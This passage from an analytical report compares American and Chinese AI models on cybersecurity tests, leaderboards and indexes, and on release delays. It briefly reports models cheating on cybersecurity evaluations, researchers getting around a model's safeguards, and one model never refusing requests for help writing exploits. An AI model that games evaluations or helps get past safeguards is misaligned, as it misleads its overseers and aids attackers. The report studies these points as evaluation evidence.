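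The first part of the study uses 70 short tasks. Of these, 18 need only a general technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and 8 need an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

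CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, using different tasks. The two institutes work together, so their findings are not fully independent, but the agreement suggests that CAISI's result was not just due to its choice of tests.

The second part is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

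V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not at the frontier even then. V4 Pro's lag on this test must therefore be at least seven months, so the headline range of 4 to 7 months is too low.

The reason for the larger gap on the simulated network is unclear. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes it as a sign that open models generalise less well than closed ones, though he is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. UK AISI is more cautious. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks, and it can't tell from the scores whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular skill or lost track of a long plan.

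UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not look for the prompts and settings that would give their best results. A low token limit can have the opposite effect and hide part of the leader's advantage. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the limit on the short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that frontier models could reliably finish from about 2 hours of human work to about 14, and newer models gained more than older ones. UK AISI checked for this effect in the open-weight study by repeating the comparison with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 give results at only one token budget.

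The fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 is difficult to assess because UK AISI has not described the internal evaluations behind the 2025 figures in the same detail. The new figure is also backward-looking. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity performance that UK AISI had recorded. UK AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

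### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2, and the two institutes tested it jointly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third in the world on one index of general ability in July, but ninth by September. Its cybersecurity results were much weaker. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the simulated network on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

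These averages can overstate a model's progress. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026) notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 17 has done less than half of the work. Kimi K3's results also varied a lot between runs. It completed the whole path in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

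On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post article, gives an average of 76% for the top American models. Kimi K3 did not reach the benchmark's highest level of success on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

A few weeks earlier, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 put that model's score on the same benchmark at 21%, with a standard error of about one point. The joint assessment does not explain why its own score for the model differs by nearly three points. The difference is a reminder that published error bars leave out some of the uncertainty, but it is much smaller than the gap between Kimi K3 and the American leaders.

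UK AISI and CAISI did not publish a lag in months for Kimi K3. In CAISI's earlier report, GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 41% on ExploitBench, compared with 32% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is therefore at least three months behind on this benchmark, but the published scores do not show how much more. Because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests. They based their estimate of its overall cybersecurity ability on ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has an unusually wide margin of error.

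The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain the weak results, but the joint assessment did not test this. Cheating can also raise a score without any gain in skill, and UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations.

### Whether the gap is widening

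CAISI's chart of V4 Pro and its rivals shows the American trend line moving further ahead of the Chinese one. The Decoder objected that the gap stayed roughly constant over the same period on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking firm.

Both charts could be accurate, because a lag that stays the same in months becomes a wider gap in points when the leader starts improving faster. CAISI's lines are also based on few models. In its July report, it fitted them only to models that had set a national record since OpenAI's o1, the first frontier reasoning model, so a single strong or weak release can change a line's slope.

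The size of the gap also depends on the tests used. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared open and closed models on two outside measures and found a gap of four months on the Artificial Analysis index and up to eight months on tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete. UK AISI suggests that developers who are behind may put more effort into well-known benchmarks, like those in the index, or that open models may have more trouble with long tasks. CAISI's results fit both explanations, since V4 Pro did worst on three tests for which DeepSeek had not reported results, and two of them involve long tasks.

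In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. The gap had widened partly because of new American releases and partly because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse.

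## Leaderboard ranks and percentage gaps

News reports usually give the gap between American and Chinese AI as a rank or a percentage rather than in months. In 2026 most of these figures came from Arena, where people vote on models' answers; LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions; or the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The percentages varied widely, with the best Chinese model 2.7% behind on Arena in March, 3% behind on LiveBench in October, and 28% behind (18 points out of 65) on the Artificial Analysis index in November.

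### Arena's ratings

An Arena user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* puts the number of users in the millions. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, which predict that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is A's rating minus B's. As on CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, but here they are the odds of winning a vote, not of solving a task.

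The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses these ratings to compare the US and China. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, a gap of 39 points, or 2.7%. By the formula, voters would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time.

The percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Predicted win rates depend only on the differences between ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing them, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would increase it to 8.4%. Dividing by a rating near 1,500 also makes large differences look small. A model that beat Dola-Seed ten times out of eleven would be only 27% ahead.

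The published percentage can change depending on which model's rating the gap is divided by. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Dividing by the higher rating gives 3.3%, and dividing by the lower gives 3.4%.

Win rates are a better guide to the trend. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, so GPT-4 would have won at least about 85% of votes against it. By February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind the leading American model, which gives the American model a win rate of 51%. Chinese models therefore closed nearly all of the gap in under two years, though it was slightly wider in March 2026 than a year earlier.

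### A small gap and a long lag

A gap of 39 points can still mean a long lag if ratings at the top rise slowly. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Arena's overall ratings for 5–11 October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, had 1,488. The 37-point gap is almost the same as in March and corresponds to a 55% win rate for the leader.

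But Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months before Kimi K3, was still third with 1,504. Its 16-point lead over Kimi K3 exceeds the margins of error (3 points for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Kimi K3). On these ratings, Kimi K3 was at least five months behind when it came out. With 17 more points, however, it would have passed every older model in the top ten, including Opus 4.6, and its lag at release would have been zero. Those 17 points would change a win rate by only two or three percentage points, so Arena's ratings are a poor basis for estimating a lag in months.

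Scores at the top of the leaderboard are close partly because voters can only reward differences they notice. Claude Fable 5, a newer and more expensive Anthropic model, had the same 1,504 points as Opus 4.6. If both answer an everyday question well, a vote between them mostly reflects taste. IT之家 similarly warns that the ratings measure users' subjective preferences, not absolute ability.

Companies may also be able to influence their ratings. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that a company can test several variants of a model privately and then publish the best one. If it tests ten equally good variants, and luck in the voting scatters their ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average until new votes correct it. Singh and colleagues also found that training on more Arena-style data improves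 results on tests derived from Arena. Both American and Chinese companies could benefit from these practices, so the gap between them is less certain and could be either overstated or understated.

### Bloomberg's 3%

LiveBench scores models on questions with known right answers, in categories such as reasoning, coding, mathematics and language, without using voters or AI judges. Bloomberg Intelligence uses it to track the gap between the US and China. Mint reports that the gap was 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% in the analysis published in October. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives the June figure as 6%, and reports an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months.

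The October figure compares DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1, with an Anthropic model that scored 83.4. Unlike an Arena rating, a LiveBench score has a real zero, so it makes sense to say that DeepSeek's model scored 3% lower. But it also lost 14% more marks, since it fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short.

The steady fall from 15% to 3% is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI notes that each LiveBench release has a fixed set of tasks, so that models can be compared fairly within that release. If Bloomberg's series covers more than one release, some of the change could come from new questions. The series also follows only the best model from each country. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst behind the figures, thinks they cast doubt on long-term American supremacy, but only three of the 15 models in the October ranking were Chinese.

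### Nine tests and their weights

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1, grouped into four categories that each count for a quarter of the score.

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
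| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Most of these tests give the percentage of tasks that a model completes. AA-Briefcase, in which models work through long office projects, produces an Elo rating instead, which Artificial Analysis turns into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A 100-point Elo lead, equivalent to winning 64% of comparisons, therefore adds 5 points on that test and 0.75 points on the whole index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have made the same lead worth 1.5 points on the index. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare the submissions, so a shared bias toward the style of American models could affect the result.

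The weights are also a matter of judgement. scaling01 objects that they are chosen by hand and don't reflect how difficult each test is, and regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, not general ability. The ECI does account for difficulty.

A single test can noticeably affect the gap between two models. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58 and 46 on the index in late October 2026. On HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions that require reasoning or specialist knowledge, they scored 68% and 37%. The test has a 10% weight, so it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so giving that test more weight would have helped it.

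*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses scores on the index to estimate how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the earliest closed model with the same score. By this method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind. CAISI, using its own tests, put GLM-5.2 six months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

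### What a logit transformation changes

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 in the October results from Artificial Analysis, according to IT之家, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. That put it 45% behind on this index. In the same month, newspapers reported it as 3% behind on a different one.

One possible explanation is that scores bunch together near the top of a bounded scale. A five-point gain from 50% to 55% cuts a model's failures by a tenth, while the same gain from 90% to 95% halves them and is usually a bigger achievement. The logit transformation of a score *s*, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), corrects for this by stretching both ends of the scale, so the first gain becomes 0.20 and the second 0.75. It is the inverse of the S-shaped curve in item response theory.

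On LiveBench, the 2.3 points between DeepSeek's model and Anthropic's become 0.16, about the same as a 4-point gap in the middle of the scale. On the Artificial Analysis index, the 26 points between DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 become 1.08. The second gap is still almost seven times the first, so compression explains only a small part of the disagreement. Most of it must come from what the two sets of tests measure. (DeepSeek updated the model in October, so the two scores may also belong to slightly different versions.)

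The logit correction is only approximate for an index that averages several tests. A score of 60 could be the average of one test on which leading models score about 95% and another on which they score about 25%. Differences on the first test would be compressed, but taking the logit of the average would barely stretch them.

scaling01 found the transformation useful for converting between indexes. A straight line fitted the relationship between Artificial Analysis scores and ECI scores badly, with errors in the same direction over long stretches. Taking the logit of the Artificial Analysis score first reduced the average error by 37%.

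### Changes of method

Artificial Analysis revises its index several times a year, which changes the scores of existing models. Three comparisons from 2026 show how these revisions affected the gap.

| Models compared | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 (version 4.1, June) | 60 and 54, a gap of 6 | 55 and 43, a gap of 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 (version 4.3) | 60 and 57, a gap of 3 | 50 and 44, a gap of 6 |
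| Best closed and best open-weight model (version 5, October) | a gap of 3 | 58 and 46, a gap of 12 |

The first row combines scores from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) with scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June. The later scores in the second row come from an Artificial Analysis post archived by the newsletter The Code. Each revision at least doubled the Chinese models' gap, even though the models didn't change.

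Private questions or hidden answers made up 60% of the index for the first time, and IT之家 suggests this caused the October change by removing the advantage developers had gained from optimising for public tests. That would fit CAISI's results on private tests. But version 5 also gave much more weight to practical work by agents, so the revision cannot show how much of the effect came from keeping questions or answers private.

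Kimi K3's results in July are evidence against a simple version of the contamination explanation. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model second on AA-Briefcase, which uses entirely private tasks, with 1,543 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,574. The model also came first on AutomationBench-AA, which has private tasks too. Artificial Analysis added AutomationBench-AA to the index in version 4.3, but Kimi K3 still lost ground to Fable 5, so other changes in that version must have outweighed the benefit it got from the added test.

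In the June revision, GPT-5.5 stayed about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, while Kimi K2.6 fell much further behind both. This does not fit well with another possible explanation, that Artificial Analysis widens every gap when it adds harder tests because the old ones no longer separate the best models. But in version 4.3, GPT-5.6 Sol also slipped from 1 point behind Fable 5 to 3, so the harder tests did not hurt only Chinese models.

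In November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18 points. The gap had grown by 15 points since version 4.3. The change of method in October accounted for 9 of those points. The other 6 came from the release of Fable 5.2, which raised the top score by 7 points while Kimi K3.1 Pro's score rose by one.

Artificial Analysis has since begun to publish a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. Its *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate based on item response theory and uses it to chart American and Chinese progress. Artificial Analysis still uses the Intelligence Index to compare current models.

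### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Within days of Kimi K3's release, commentators cited different measures to argue either that China had caught up or that it was still months behind.

| Measure | Date | Kimi K3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | July | First |
| Moonshot's 35 chosen benchmarks | July | Ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 |
| Artificial Analysis index | July | Third, with 57 points to Fable 5's 60 |
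| Preliminary ECI | July | 155.5, between two American models released in February and March |
| Artificial Analysis index | September | Ninth |
| Arena, overall | October | 16th |

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* argued that China had caught up, because Kimi K3 matched models that had defined the American frontier only weeks earlier. Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena's text leaderboard and, according to Axios, cost 40% less. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months, but Axios thought that lead might have collapsed. It also argued that even if American companies pulled ahead again, China had shown that it could close the gap quickly.

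Results from Artificial Analysis support part of this. The top three models on its index were within three points of each other, and the two ahead of Kimi K3 had been on sale for 37 days and 7 days. Kimi K3's price advantage was less consistent. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost per task at $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, but only $1.04 for the higher-scoring GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-Briefcase, Kimi K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

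scaling01 argued that China had not caught up, and objected first to the choice of tests. Of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement, 24 tested vision or work as an agent. None covered long documents, cybersecurity or biology, and there was little serious mathematics. At the time, agent tasks and short coding problems also made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 could therefore be excellent at the things these tests emphasise and still be behind overall, as its results on FrontierMath and in cybersecurity suggest.

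scaling01 then measured the lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind by comparison with the nearest American models, and 2.9 months behind by the trend lines. On the preliminary ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the nearest models, and 6.1 months behind by the trend lines. The long-run projections disagreed even more. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese trend line would overtake the American one in late 2027, but on the ECI it would never catch up.

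scaling01 used Kimi K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict an ECI of 158.3, which was 2.8 points above the preliminary result, or a little over two months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's September version put Kimi K3 at 157.3, which removed most of the discrepancy, but the lag to the nearest models did not change.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the Axios headline. Kimi K3 reached the American frontier in front-end coding and came close to it in some office work, including on private tests. In general ability, it was probably four to six months behind. That lag is near the bottom of the range that Axios said Kimi K3 had overturned, and similar to the lag of other leading Chinese models that year. The commercial argument does not depend on the lag, since customers may prefer a cheaper model that is good enough and can run on their own machines.

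Kimi K3 later fell in the rankings even though the model had not changed. It dropped to fourth on the Artificial Analysis index as soon as Claude Opus 5 came out. By September, according to The Korea Times, new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had pushed it down to ninth. Ranks also depend on how many versions of a model a leaderboard includes, so a company can lower a rival's rank by listing more versions of its best models without improving any of them. In Arena's October ranking, seven of the top ten entries were Anthropic models, and Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each appeared twice with different settings.

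### National indexes

Some national rankings of AI strength combine the quality of a country's models with investment, government policy, patents and publications. These rankings can help judge how large or well supported a country's AI industry is, but they do not measure frontier capability. Fortune reports that China leads the world in AI patents, publications and the use of robots, although the best model on Arena was American. A country could rise in an index that counts publications by publishing more papers, even if its best model stayed the same. If the index counts investment, a country could also rise by spending money on a data centre that may not produce a better model until the following year, or at all.

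## What release dates and test conditions hide

All the lags so far count from the day a developer released a model. The developer had a working model before that day, and the wait can be longer in one country than in the other. The lag in capability is therefore

lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay,

where each delay runs from having a working model to releasing it. Equal delays cancel out. If American companies held their models for three months and Chinese companies held theirs for two weeks, Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months (on the shorter count) would really be about 7 months.

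### The three dates of Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a long delay. Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's training and safety tests, says that staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic released the model on 7 April, but only to a small number of partners and only for defensive cybersecurity, because it could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with extra safety training.

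Epoch AI had no general score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 estimated one by converting the model's score on Anthropic's version of the index. The result was 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. The table combines that estimate with the scores in Epoch AI's September list. The last column uses scaling01's projection that a Chinese model will reach 161 on 7 March 2027.

| Date used | US lead on 1 March (points) | US lead on 10 April (points) | Kimi K3's lag at release (months) | Wait for a Chinese match (months) |
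|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February (internal use) | 12.8 | 10.2 | 4.7 | 12.4 |
| 7 April (selected partners) | 8.0 | 10.2 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| 9 June (Fable 5 on sale) | 8.0 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

The choice of date changes the score gap by up to 4.8 points and the wait by three and a half months, but it hardly affects Kimi K3's lag. Measured by release dates, that lag starts with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, only nine days after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview.

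The February date is probably too early for a score of 161, because staff were using an early version then and the published results come from the final one. The model must have reached its final level between 24 February and 7 April.

A delayed release changes a backward-looking lag a lot only when the lag is counted from the delayed model, as with OpenAI's o3. According to Epoch AI's December 2025 table, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 is seven and a half months behind counting from the release, as calculated earlier, and 11.4 months behind counting from the announcement, although the model that OpenAI announced may not have been identical to the one it released.

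### How far ahead internal models are

Some commentators suppose that American companies' internal models run four to six months ahead of their public ones. If so, Kimi K3 was 8 to 11 months behind the internal models, without allowing for Chinese release delays. Cases with known dates give smaller figures.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7, on 23 April, 58 days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview. By that comparison, Mythos Preview was less than two months ahead of any model on sale. But Epoch AI's revisions raised Fable 5's score from 160 in July to 162.5 in September, and Mythos Preview might have gained as much. In that case, the first public model to match it was Fable 5, released 105 days (three and a half months) after staff started using Mythos Preview. OpenAI released o3 just under four months after announcing it.

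The evidence supports a delay of two to four months, but it comes from only two models. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its hacking ability, so its delay may well be longer than usual. But companies could also have stronger models that they have never described. In July, scaling01 guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 and were holding them back because of legal uncertainty. Both companies had even newer models on the market by November, which fits the guess but doesn't show that GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 were already finished in July.

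The internal lead also varies by skill. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cybersecurity index. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out on 28 May. But GPT-5.5 scored higher on the other cybersecurity benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, by 71% to 66%. The lead in writing exploits therefore lasted longer than the lead in general ability or in cybersecurity as a whole.

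Release dates don't capture all of the difference between a lab's internal and public models, because the public version lacks some of the abilities. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic's researchers use both Fable and the stronger, unreleased Mythos to automate much of their own work. Fable's safeguards stop outside customers from using it for frontier AI development. The models researchers have therefore matter more than the models customers can buy in predicting which country will build the next model first.

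### Delays caused by the US government

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering it, or its restricted counterpart Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after nineteen days, but could offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations.

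At the government's request, OpenAI next gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June instead of launching it openly. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Epoch AI dates the release to 9 July, so the delay was 13 days.

Neither delay changed the lag on the ECI. Fable 5 is 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, which counts as a tie under Epoch AI's one-point rule, and GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro. The lag on the Artificial Analysis index is more sensitive to such delays. Fable 5 was the first American model to score above Kimi K3 on that index, giving a lag of 37 days. If the Commerce Department had acted before the launch and Fable 5 had first gone on sale on 1 July, the lag would have been 15 days, even though what either country could build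 would have been the same.

If the Trump administration's reviews of frontier models before release become longer, American release dates will slip and the measured lag will shrink. These delays will be hard to see. As of October, the administration had still not published its review framework. Outsiders do not know which models it covers, among other things, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut the administration's own strategy for winning the race.

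### Delays on the Chinese side

There is little public evidence about unreleased Chinese models. Epoch AI's December table shows one short delay, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which has a publication date of 5 September 2025 and a release date of 24 September. Open-weight models can also have two release dates. Axios reported that Moonshot would publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 11 days after launching it as a service. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Chinese developers therefore now stage some releases, as American developers do.

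scaling01 argues that American companies test for safety much more thoroughly and that this could add another month to the true lag, but offers no measurements. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes Chinese companies as having a faster release cycle. The dates in Epoch AI's list do not obviously bear this out, since OpenAI brought out four numbered versions of its main model between February and early July 2026 and Z.ai brought out three. In any case, a company can release models often and still hold each one for months.

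A newer problem is that outsiders may be unable to test a released model properly. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max Preview without benchmark scores, a parameter count or any announced plan to publish the weights. It was available only by monthly subscription, with no pay-per-use access for programmers, according to OhmyNews' Korean report *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Three months earlier Alibaba had promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top line. Outside testers usually need either weights or programming access, so such a model could be China's best without raising the measured Chinese frontier.

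Not every developer is moving toward closed releases. In August, Tencent published the weights of a preview of its Hy4 model and said it would release the full version's weights later.

### A forecast for the same two models

scaling01's July estimates put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. They also predicted that China would need much longer than that to match Mythos Preview, counting from 7 April.

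| Trend used | Predicted match | Months after 7 April | 90% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's models | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1–10.6 |
| Z.ai's models | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6–12.5 |
| All Chinese frontier models | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 8.7–14.4 |

The two kinds of lag would be equal if both countries improved steadily at the same rate. They differ here because Mythos Preview was a jump. When Kimi K3 came out, 3.3 months had already passed since 7 April, and Kimi K3 was still 5.5 points short of 161 on the scores of the time. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, closing that distance takes another 4.8 months, for a total of about 8. (scaling01's fitted line gives a slightly later date.)

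The intervals cover uncertainty in the trend but assume that Mythos Preview's score of 161 is correct. Kimi K3 is at 157.3 in Epoch AI's revised scores, so at the same pace a Moonshot model would reach 161 in late October. If Mythos Preview's score also rose by as much as Fable 5's, to 163.5, a Moonshot model would not match it until late December.

By early December 2026 it was too soon to judge the forecast, since all three central dates were still to come. The next Chinese releases on Epoch AI's list, DeepSeek's updated V4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 154.4 and 156.4, so neither beat Kimi K3. OhmyNews reports that on two tests of practical programming work, the later DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which both score between 161 and 162 on the ECI. But it scored 37% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, compared with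 56% for Opus 5. A Chinese model had thus reached roughly Mythos Preview's level in some agent work within about seven months, sooner than forecast, but not in knowledge and reasoning.

HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.5 points on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, in November, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.6. That is a clear American lead, and there is no obvious reason why a Chinese test would favour American models. But Gemini 4 Argon is much newer than Mythos Preview, so the result cannot show whether a Chinese model has reached Mythos Preview's April level.

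The "nine months" in Tom's Hardware's November article is also a forecast. It is how far behind Chinese models could fall if American companies block distillation and Chinese developers lose access to rented chips. The article starts from a gap of three to six months, Mozilla's September estimate for open-weight models. Headlines that say China is nine months behind present this conditional forecast as a measurement.

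### Reasoning effort, tools and prompts

A model's score also depends on how testers run the model. Most recent models can spend more or fewer tokens on reasoning before they answer. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi points out that all of Kimi K3's published results used maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than Fable or Sol use on similar tests. This is one reason thezvi thinks Kimi K3 was really about six months behind, and at least four.

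Giving every model the same number of tokens may not be fairer, because it would favour the more efficient American models, whereas giving each the same amount of money would favour the cheaper Chinese ones. On the Artificial Analysis index in August, GLM-5.3 at maximum effort scored 60 and cost $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and cost $2.34.

Combined indexes can completely hide the effect of reasoning effort. Epoch AI's December table lists GPT-5.1 four times, with no, low, medium and high reasoning, and gives the same ECI of 150.2 each time. The index therefore can't show how much of a lag comes from differences in effort.

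Tools produce the largest measured effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, search and code execution raised Opus 5 from 56.3% to 63.6% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 36.8% to 63.9%, closing a gap of almost 20 points. Tools can make up for missing knowledge, and people use models with tools, so the comparison with tools may be closer to ordinary work. But the exam's questions are public, and a model that can search the web may find the answers.

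The software that runs an agent also affects its score. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token limits. A developer's published score is therefore not directly comparable with a CAISI score for a rival model.

Even the wording of a prompt can change which model is ahead. With Z.ai's suggested prompt, GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on two of CAISI's three maths tests. Without that prompt, its scores were 5–10% lower, and a 5% drop would be enough to put it behind both Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on all three.

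The same drop looks larger on CAISI's scale, which uses item response theory. Falling from 98% to 93% cuts the odds of success by a factor of 3.7, which equals about 230 points if the questions are equally hard. That is half of GPT-5.5's overall lead over V4 Pro, but the effect on an overall rating would be much smaller because maths is only one domain. CAISI's report describes no similar search for prompts that suit the American models.

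### Compressed models and safeguards

Companies often serve a compressed version of a model to save memory. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 8-bit weights instead of the original 16-bit weights because Z.ai appears to serve the 8-bit version. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own scores on a science test and a maths test to check that compression had not made the model much worse.

That check is reassuring for single questions but less so for long tasks, where small errors compound. OhmyNews calculates that an agent working through 20 steps finishes 36% of the time if it has a 5% chance of error at each step, and less than 4% of the time if that chance is 15%. A loss of accuracy too small to notice on an exam could therefore matter in a long programming job. CAISI did not publish a comparison of the two versions on agent tasks.

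CAISI measured the American models' capabilities on versions without the separate systems that normally block dangerous requests, which is the right choice for comparing what each country can build. GLM-5.2 had no such system to turn off. All the models kept the refusals they had learned in training.

Testing models with their safeguards off is the wrong choice for comparing what customers can do. CAISI also ran ten ExploitBench tasks with the American models' normal safeguards back on, and counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. The check did not measure how far the American models' scores would fall, but the weaker Chinese model may have been more useful to someone who wanted help writing an exploit in July 2026.

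## Counting each bloc's AI chips

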